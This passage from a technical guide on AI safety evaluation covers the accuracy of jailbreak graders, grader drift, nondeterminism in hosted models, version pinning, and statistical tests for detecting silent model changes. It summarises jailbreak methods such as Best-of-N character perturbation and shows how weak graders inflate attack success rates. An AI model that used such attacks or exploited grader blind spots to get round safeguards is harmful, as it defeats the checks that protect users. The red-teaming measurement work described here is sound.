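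The case against open-weight graders is mainly about accuracy, and Schwinn and colleagues provide evidence for it. They used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models. The safety grader StrongREJECT selected the answers it scored as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of them, or about 22%, to be harmful.

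The researchers then tested four other open-weight safety graders, including HarmBench's own classifier. They used 2,746 of the answers, half harmful and half harmless, so a grader that guessed at random would get about 50% right. The paper reports the four graders' average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another. HarmBench's classifier got 45% right on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

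Schwinn and colleagues blame differences between the answers the graders were trained on and the ones they had to grade. Some attacks add strings of odd characters to a request, and the tested model may reply with garbled text that resembles neither a normal refusal nor a normal harmful answer. Models also differ in style, and some subjects are harder to grade than others. A grader may easily recognise a bomb recipe but have trouble with subtle propaganda.

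These errors are more likely to affect the result when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N randomly changes the spelling and characters of a request and sends up to 10,000 versions to find one whose answer the grader flags. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 tries, and the evaluator would need only one to record a success.

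To correct for this, Schwinn and colleagues multiply the attack success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

Suppose Best-of-N appears to succeed on 180 of the 200 fraud requests, but only 20% of the flagged answers are harmful. The corrected number of successes is 36. A simpler attack that appears to succeed on 100 requests, with 60% of the flagged answers harmful, has a corrected number of 60 and is more effective. The researchers found a similar reversal in one comparison in their own data, where Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate.

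The near-chance accuracy was measured only on answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it does not apply to safety grading in general. The sample left out thousands of plain refusals that almost any grader would label correctly. The human raters also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so a grader with a stricter definition would score lower. Because the study tested no hosted graders, it can't show that they would do better. The result is still a serious warning for anyone who uses one of the tested graders to compare attacks, because a reported attack success rate depends on exactly these flagged answers.

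Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request before trusting that the attack worked. They also offer a smaller benchmark of 41 requests on which the graders averaged 70%. The smaller benchmark gives more reliable scores but leaves out the subjects that graders find hardest, so a good result on it supports a narrower safety claim.

### A grader that stays the same can become wrong

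An accurate grader may become less accurate even if its weights stay the same, because the models it grades keep changing. For example, a grader trained in 2024 may have learned that refusals begin with "I'm sorry". A newer assistant might decline to write a fake tax letter by explaining how to report tax scams, without apologising. The old grader could label this response as compliance.

Singh and colleagues measured this kind of ageing on questions with known answers, which avoids arguments about what counts as harmful. They used one set of olympiad-style mathematics problems and one set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems on a typical try, and newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models as graders, using three training methods. Each grader saw a correct and an incorrect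 answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one regardless of which came first.

All nine graders trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, on both sets of questions. This alone doesn't prove that the graders had become outdated, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. So the researchers also trained graders on the newer answers and gave both groups the same test. The newly trained graders did better every time, by up to 7.6 percentage points in mathematics. The effects were smaller on the multiple-choice questions, and neither set of results shows how quickly a safety grader would become outdated.

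The new graders did about as well as the old ones on the older models' answers, and sometimes better, which is encouraging for an evaluator who wants to re-score old outputs. Continuing to train an old grader on newer answers also recovered much of the loss. But most graders did worse on questions they had not seen in training, so an evaluator who adds new types of fraud to the test needs to check the grader again even if the assistant hasn't changed.

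Retraining can bring back the dependence on a vendor that the evaluator was trying to avoid. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the example judgments that their graders learned from.

### Panels and people

Combining several graders can reduce the effect of their individual faults without eliminating it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels that decided by majority vote. The panel that best resisted superficial changes consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose the last two partly because one tended to favour the first answer and the other the second. Apologies and the order of the answers still swayed this panel, but much less than they swayed most single graders.

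The panel did not bring the verdicts closer to human judgment. It agreed with people 70% of the time. A panel of all the larger models agreed with people 71% of the time, the same rate as Llama 3 70B alone. Schwinn and colleagues found even less benefit under attack. On some requests, their four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One grader was right only 17% of the time when the other three had all mislabelled an answer. Safety graders often make the same mistakes, which limits how much voting can help.

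A panel of hosted models also costs more and is harder to keep unchanged. Three providers have three sets of terms and three shutdown dates, and the panel changes as soon as one model is shut down. Panels are probably most useful for finding doubtful answers. If two graders label an answer "refused" and one labels it "complied", a person should read it. The person should also read some answers on which all three agree, because comparing the graders won't reveal mistakes they all make.

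People are slow, and their work needs checking too. At a minute per answer, the 6,642 labels that Schwinn and colleagues collected would take about 111 hours. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and obtained the rest through Labelbox, a data-labelling company whose workers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with them on whether the answer was harmful in 95% of cases. Some material also requires specialists. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had experts from ActiveFence, an outside company, label the answers about child sexual abuse.

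Human labels remain usable after the people who made them have left, which is a large advantage for long-running evaluations. An evaluator can test any future grader against 150 stored answers with human labels. If a grader matches 135 of the labels, its true accuracy on similar answers is probably between about 84% and 94%. That is precise enough to reject a grader that is close to guessing, but not to choose between two good ones.

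### Which option to choose for each job

| Option | Accuracy | Cost | How long it lasts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | May be best on technical questions; no clear lead in safety grading | A few dollars per 1,000 short answers | Until the provider withdraws it or cuts off access | The provider |
| Open-weight model run by the evaluator | Varies; fine-tuned graders age | Hardware and staff time | As long as the evaluator keeps the file and settings | The evaluator |
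| Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Same weights, but settings may differ | Charged by use | Sometimes only weeks, but the evaluator can move it | The hosting company |
| Panel of hosted graders | About the same as its best member; style matters less | The sum of its members | Until the first member goes | Several providers |
| People | Usually the standard for judging the others | About an hour per 60 short answers | Stored labels last; the team may not | The evaluator or a labelling company |

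The best starting point for a grader is a general open-weight model with written instructions, which the evaluator runs and saves along with its settings. It should come from a different company than the tested model. Before using it, the evaluator should compare its grades with human labels on at least 150 answers from the models under test, and repeat the check with fresh answers whenever a new generation of models arrives. If the open-weight grader fails the check and a hosted one passes, it makes sense to use the hosted one and store every answer for its eventual replacement. In tests with attacks, people should also label a sample of the flagged answers before anyone publishes a success rate.

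An attacker should also be an open-weight model if possible, since a provider may close an account that is constantly used to write harmful prompts. If the evaluator wants to claim that an assistant resists strong attackers, a weak attacker's failure is poor evidence. The evaluator should then add the strongest hosted attacker that a provider will permit, along with skilled people, and report those results separately.

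For simulating a user, how long a model will remain available matters more than whether it is among the most capable. A model below the frontier can play a retired man asking about his savings, as long as it plays him the same way next year. An open-weight model is the natural choice, once people have read enough of its conversations to confirm that it behaves like a customer and does not, for instance, warn about the scam in the scenario.

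## Pinning a version, and what a pin leaves open

Pinning a snapshot fixes which model does the grading, but the grade also depends on how the request and the reply are handled. The provider may add hidden instructions or block a reply, its software determines how the arithmetic is rounded, and the evaluator's own code has to classify the reply as "refused" or "complied". The table lists what has to stay the same for a helper model to behave the same way twice, and whether the evaluator can fix each item, only record it, or do neither.

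| What has to stay the same | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the evaluator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Fix, if the provider offers a snapshot | Fix |
| Weights | Neither; the evaluator relies on the provider's promise | Fix, by saving the file |
| Numerical precision | Usually neither; some services offer a choice for open-weight models | Fix |
| Serving software and hardware | Neither, apart from an identifier that some services return | Fix |
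| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Fix those the provider accepts; record the defaults for the rest | Fix |
| Hidden system prompt and filters | Neither; record any refusals they cause | None, unless the evaluator adds them |
| The evaluator's own prompt | Fix | Fix |
| Code that reads the answer | Fix | Fix |

### Names that move and names that stay put

A model name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot, so an evaluator has to look up which it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from its names with the 4.6 generation.

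OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is less clear because it gives only one name, gpt-6-astra, in a list meant for both snapshots and aliases, so a reader can't tell whether the name might move. By contrast, OpenAI moved chat-latest to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026 and plans to keep updating it, according to its *Changelog*.

Pointing an alias to a different model version can reverse a safety result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in two months through the same alias, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

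In an older study, the best-known comparison of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including mathematics, medical exam questions, programming and sensitive questions. The study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that when the models had to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. When they had to count the "happy numbers" in a range, a puzzle about adding the squares of digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* reports that GPT-3.5 answered 2% of the sensitive questions in March and 8% in June, while GPT-4's rate dropped to 5%.

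Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can change how the model responds to a prompt without removing what it can do. For example, the June GPT-4 added explanatory text around its code. The study had counted code as a success only if it ran exactly as returned, so answers with the extra text counted as failures.

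They also found that the first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all of them prime. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them not prime. This suggests that the main change between the two versions was in which answer GPT-4 guessed.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from that larger test. They drew these numbers at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with those endings. The March version may have done more than check the last digit, but its score is weak evidence that it could test for primes. Much of the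 drop also came from the instruction to think step by step, which the June version ignored. Without that instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%.

The distinction between behaviour and ability is little help to someone who uses the model as a grader. If the model becomes stricter about what counts as a refusal, the measured refusal rate falls, even if the model could still apply the old standard with a different prompt.

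The March and June models were separately named snapshots. An evaluator whose code used only the name "gpt-4" could have moved from one to the other without changing any code, while one who had pinned the March snapshot would have stayed on it. The study therefore gives a good reason to pin a version, and it contains no evidence that a pinned snapshot changed.

### Why a fixed model can still give different answers

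Even a snapshot with unchanged weights can label the same answer "refused" on one run and "complied" on another. A temperature above zero explains some of this variation. But hosted models often vary even at temperature zero, where always picking the most probable next token should produce the same reply every time.

Horace He explained the main reason in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

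A provider's server handles requests from many customers in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. For speed, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the rounding. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the grader's label, but it can if the grader puts "refused" at 50.01% and "complied" at 49.99%.

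In He's experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical throughout. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fixed order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. That slowdown is minor for someone who runs a grader on their own hardware, but a customer of a hosted model can't choose to use the fixed order.

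*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of medical agents, tests He's explanation more directly. On a server with no other traffic, each of 12 test cases produced the same text all 20 times at temperature zero. When the researchers sent other requests to the server at the same time, four of the 12 produced more than one text.

Like batch size, the number and type of graphics chips can change the replies, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is larger in models that reason before they answer, because one different word near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning. A grader that writes out its reasons therefore has more points at which its verdict can change than one that returns only a label.

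### How much the differences matter

Most of these differences change a reply's wording but not its label. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran the same models on the same encoded prompts at temperature zero. Only 12% to 58% of the replies were identical, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels changed, and the changes to and from refusal almost cancelled out. In the fraud test, changing 4% of the labels would affect eight of the 200 answers. If four changed in each direction, the refusal rate would stay at 75%.

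A change in the serving software may also have little effect. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examined a common way to speed up a model, in which a smaller model drafts tokens and the larger one checks them. Across more than 48,000 samples from two model families, the largest difference in safety results was equivalent to a change of about one percentage point in a rate near 50%. But the individual comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about seven or eight points or more, and the study covered only one version of one serving program.

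Results are less stable on longer tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model tried them twice at temperature zero. An agent builds on its own earlier steps, so an early difference can spread. Simulated users and attacker models also build on their earlier turns, so their conversations are likely to vary more than a grader's labels.

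The variation can even change which model looks safest. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same four models twice on 200 prompts, with one answer per prompt and no deliberate randomness. One training method came out safer than the untreated baseline in one run and less safe in the other. When the same grader judged the saved answers from the second run five more times, its verdicts were fairly consistent. But the tested models had given different answers in the two runs, which regrading saved answers can't detect. The paper's main results use eight answers per prompt instead.

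### When the provider removes a control

An evaluator who doesn't set the temperature gets the provider's default. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev, the open-source safety evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute, called its grader without setting a temperature, and the provider silently used 1.0. When Tamba repeated the same run, borderline answers switched between pass and fail. Over 20 runs, the disagreement on a single answer reached about 50%, the rate expected from random labels.

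Tamba then made 690 calls under seven conditions, using models from two providers. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. One or two of the seven borderline answers still changed under a stricter setting that allows the model to consider only its most probable token.

The seven answers were all hard cases, so the result doesn't mean that one answer in seven is unstable in a normal test. If the grader labels ten of the 200 fraud answers at random, with even odds, and the rest consistently, the refusal rate will usually stay within about 1.5 points of its average. This variation is a problem mainly if the company has a rule such as "release the assistant if it refuses at least 75%", because an assistant at the limit might pass one day and fail the next.

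Newer models may not offer even this partial solution. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, as Tamba points out. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, rejects a temperature of zero, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026). An evaluator whose grader model is shut down may therefore find no equivalent setting on its replacement.

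In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), researchers graded the programming homework of 23 students five times with each of several OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of zero, gave 15 students identical scores in all five runs. GPT-5, whose minimum temperature was 1, did so for only three. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. Teams that chose GPT-4.1 for its stability will have to replace it by January.

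A higher temperature mostly adds noise and does not make a grader stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 11 models score essays at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the model, but moved each model's average by no more than nine points out of 1,000. Evaluators who can no longer set the temperature can therefore make up for much of the loss by grading each answer several times and taking the majority label, though this won't correct a grader that is lenient every time. Three rounds of the fraud test with GPT-4.1 would cost $1.68 instead of 56 cents. The evaluator should publish how often the rounds disagree, as Tamba recommends.

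Providers have also cut back support for the seed, a number that is supposed to make a model repeat the same random choices. OpenAI introduced it in November 2023, along with a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company changes its serving set-up (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023). Microsoft offers the same features on its cloud service but promises only its best effort to repeat an answer. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Anthropic has no seed setting, according to *ToolFailBench* (2026).

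Even where a seed is available, setting it may have no effect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, through an intermediary, and got matching replies in none of four comparisons. On a server the researchers ran themselves, all 34 calls matched. Four comparisons are very few. The hosted replies also came without a fingerprint, so the researchers could not rule out that a company along the way had discarded the seed.

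Intermediary services can hide such problems. *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a forum thread about the coding tool Cursor, describes requests that failed because Cursor still sent a temperature setting to a model that no longer accepted one. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, ignores the setting for the same model and lets the request through. An evaluator who uses OpenRouter might therefore publish "temperature 0" without knowing that the setting had no effect.

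For newer Claude models, OpenRouter also used to ignore one of its settings for the amount of reasoning. On 22 June 2026 it began passing the setting on. A grader with that setting in its code could have started to reason for longer or shorter that day, though neither the evaluator nor Anthropic had changed anything.

### Hidden instructions, filters and the evaluator's own code

Anthropic says that it keeps the weights behind each model ID fixed but may change the software around them, including the safety classifiers that screen requests and replies. It says these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that customers have no practical way to verify that a hosted model has stayed the same. Researchers have, however, developed methods for detecting changes.

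A provider may also put its own instructions in front of the evaluator's prompt. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher who wanted a dated version of GPT-5's chat model was willing to let those instructions stay secret if they didn't change. That is reasonable for a grader too, because an evaluator can measure how a grader with unknown instructions compares with human labels, but the measurement loses its value if the instructions change.

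Filters can leave the worst answers ungraded, as account suspensions can. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. If a classifier declines a request, the response has a success code, with "refusal" in a separate field, so a program that checks only for error codes will treat it as a normal reply. Customers can also have another model answer declined requests automatically, but an evaluator should leave this option off because it would let a second grader label some of the worst answers.

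The evaluator controls the last two items on the list, the prompt and the code that reads the reply, but can still get them wrong. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the program that repeated the grading counted an answer as safe whenever the call to the grader failed, and it did not record how many calls failed. If the calls had failed for the 20 worst answers in the fraud test, counting those answers as refusals would have raised the refusal rate from 75% to 85%, while leaving them out would have raised it to 83%.

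A new model can also break code that used to work. Replies from Claude Opus 5.5 can begin with an empty block that stands for the model's reasoning, so code that reads the first block may find no label. Forcing a model to call a particular tool is one way to make a grader return its label in a fixed format, but Opus 5.5 rejects requests that do this. Its default reasoning effort is "medium", while Claude Opus 5's was "high". If an evaluator changed only the model name, some of these differences would cause errors and others would change the grades.

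### What to write down

Here are two invented entries for the grader in the fraud test. Both describe the same run.

| Field | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus, latest | claude-opus-5-5, which Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot |
| Provider and route | API | Anthropic's own service, no intermediary |
| Precision and serving software | | Not disclosed |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | No temperature sent; effort set to "medium"; limit of 4,000 tokens |
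| Filters | | Refusals logged; automatic switch to another model turned off |
| Prompt | Standard refusal prompt | `grader_prompt_v3.txt`, saved with the results |
| Reading the reply | Automatic | `read_label.py`, version 1.2; accepts only "refused" or "complied" |
| Failed or unreadable replies | Counted as safe | Marked "unscored"; number published |
| Repeats | | Three per answer; majority label; disagreements published |
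| Date of run | December | 5 December 2026 |

Writing "not disclosed" is better than leaving a blank, which could also mean that nobody checked. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) used hosted open-weight models and could record more. It fixed both the hosting company and the numerical precision, since a company may serve a model at several precisions under one name. It also saved the company's name and an identifier for every reply, which would show if any had come from another host.

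Evaluators should write the entry when they run the test. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) set no temperature anywhere in its code and looked up the defaults in August 2026, for work that began in June. It found a default of 1.0 for both models it used. But a provider can change a default in two months, and its current documentation may not mention the old one.

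The evaluator should store the grader's raw replies with the entry. If someone later finds that the code counted "not refused" as "refused", the evaluator can correct the code and recalculate the rate without sending another request, even if the grader is no longer available.

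## Checking whether a pinned model has changed

A good record shows which model the evaluator asked for, but it can't show whether the provider kept serving that model in the same way, which even the provider sometimes doesn't know.

### A change that a provider confirmed

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. The software news site InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's own account. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on other servers corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third fault was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. It affected how the system chose the next token and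 lasted almost two weeks for Claude Haiku 3.5.

If an evaluator had graded the 200 fraud answers with Sonnet 4 in that worst hour, about 32 of the requests would have gone to the wrong servers, even though the model name in the evaluator's log would still have been correct.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes, and on 17 September it linked to a full explanation. Someone who used Opus 4.1 as a grader on 26 August therefore waited three weeks to learn what had gone wrong.

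Anthropic said that it never lowers model quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison 2025). In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same frozen file and that the company saw no place "where drift could happen" (Willison 2025). The 2025 faults showed that routing, server settings and compilers can all change a model's answers while the file stays the same.

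In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced a later round of complaints to three changes in its products. It had changed the default reasoning effort, introduced a caching method that dropped earlier reasoning, and told the model to be less wordy. The changes affected the coding tool Claude Code, Cowork and the Agent SDK (a kit for building agents), but not customers who called the models directly through the API. An evaluator whose simulated user runs on the Agent SDK should therefore record the kit's version as well as the model's.

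### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

Evaluators can test for changes themselves, but they have to compare how often the model gives each answer. Sending the same request twice and looking for a difference isn't enough, because even an unchanged hosted model's answers vary with the load on its server.

Suppose a model starts its reply to a certain prompt with "Yes" in 70 of 100 tries in March. Chance could easily explain a drop to 66 of 100 in June, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop to 40.

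*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formally states the problem as testing whether a model's distribution of answers in one period, P, equals its distribution in a later period, Q. The test assumes that P = Q and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if that assumption is true. The evaluator chooses a threshold, often 0.05, and treats any smaller p-value as a sign of change. With a threshold of 0.05, an unchanged model will set off a false alarm in about 5% of tests. The test's power is the share of real changes that it detects.

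### Log probability tracking

If the probability of "Yes" falls from 70% to 68%, an evaluator counting answers would need more than 8,000 replies from each period to detect the change reliably. But some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These would show the fall directly, as a change from −0.357 to −0.386.

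*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin and three colleagues, turns this into a cheap test:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Services return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Do this N times in each of two periods.
3. For each token, average the log probabilities within each period. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
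4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Shuffle the 2N replies into two random groups of N and repeat the calculation. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

Step 4 gives the test statistic

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods.

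Here is an invented example with four replies per period and two tokens:

| Reply | "Hello", March | "Hello", June | "It", March | "It", June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.62 | −1.18 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.58 | −1.22 | −0.98 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| Average | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Hello" and 0.20 for "It", so S = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and its mirror image give a value as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, the evaluator would conclude that something had changed.

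The prompt "x" can reveal a change in how a model grades fraud answers because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights, which shifts the probabilities for unrelated prompts too. The researchers also tried longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, but these improved detection by only about 1%.

The researchers tested the method on five small open-weight models and 58 altered versions of each. They trained some versions briefly on new conversations, deleted some of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer texts, and with a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

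| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the quiz is small, and the margins of error overlap. The difference in cost is very large, even at OpenAI's listed price for GPT-4.1, which is a third lower than the researchers assumed. All three methods performed poorly on changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes a model much less.

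### How often hosted models change

The same researchers used the method on 189 real endpoints from ten providers, sending each an hourly request for more than four months of 2025. They couldn't use a threshold of 0.05 because hourly tests would have produced more than one false alarm per endpoint per day. Instead, they compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24 and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

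This rule is very strict, because an S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the March and June example would not have counted. The results below are therefore a count of large, lasting changes, and the AUC of 0.915 doesn't describe how many changes this rule catches.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
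|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

An endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.

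No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm, on a model hosted by Chutes, probably came from a superficial change in how the service displayed tokens.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, partly because the researchers watched more of them. But open-weight endpoints also changed more often, about 1.1 times a year compared with about 0.3 for closed ones, assuming that OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models and the other providers served only open-weight ones. An evaluator who chose an open-weight grader for its stability, but paid a company to host it, may have ended up with a less stable grader than GPT-4.1.

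The company serving a model also seems to matter. One of the two changes at Azure was to GPT-4o, while the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o served by OpenAI showed no change. The study lists the Azure endpoint without a date, so the change may only reflect an alias moving to a newer snapshot.

OpenAI's record is reassuring, but it is still compatible with each endpoint changing about 0.4 times a year. If endpoints change independently at a constant rate of r times a year, the chance of seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is e^(−6.9r), which is 5% when r is 0.43. Independence is doubtful, because one update to OpenAI's servers could affect all 19 endpoints at once. If every update did, the study would be equivalent to watching one endpoint for little more than four months, and the true rate could be much higher.

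At the overall rate of 0.86 changes a year, the chance that an endpoint changes at least once in six months is 1 − e^(−0.86 × 0.5), or about 35%. This assumes that all 37 alarms were real and that every endpoint changes at the same constant rate, though the table suggests that the second assumption is wrong. At Fireworks' rate, the chance would be about 67%. If OpenAI's rate were 0.43, which its record allows, the chance would be about 20%. Even at that rate, an evaluator who compares a January result with a July one should check for changes.

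### When the service returns only text

Most services don't return log probabilities. The researchers could reach 710 of the endpoints on OpenRouter's list, and 164 of those (23%) returned them. These included the GPT-4.1 models, which were shut down in January. Access can also get worse. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models if they were sent through OpenRouter, though it still accepted those sent directly.

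Model Equality Testing needs only text. The evaluator sends the same prompts in both periods, with the temperature at 1 so that the replies vary, and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The test then calculates

D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

where W₁ is the average number of matches between two old replies, W₂ is the average between two new ones, and B is the average between an old reply and a new one. Suppose two old replies match in 12 places on average, two new ones in 14, and an old and a new one in only 10. Then D is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. As with log probabilities, shuffling the replies shows how large D can get by chance.

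Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and ten replies to each. The median power, or chance of detecting a difference, was 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text. They then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta released, and 11 differed. Each check cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Endpoints from Together AI, Microsoft and Deepinfra passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

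Later studies found the test weaker. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. The same study found large differences between copies of one model that ran on different serving software, so some of the 11 failures may reflect ordinary software differences. This matters less to an evaluator who compares an endpoint with its own earlier replies, because that evaluator also wants to know when the serving software changes.

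An evaluator with a trusted copy of an open-weight model can also run a test that *DiFR* (2025) attributes to Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the evaluator generates about 100 replies on the trusted copy, gets one from the hosted service, and ranks the hosted reply among the others using the trusted model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, all ranks should be equally common over many prompts.

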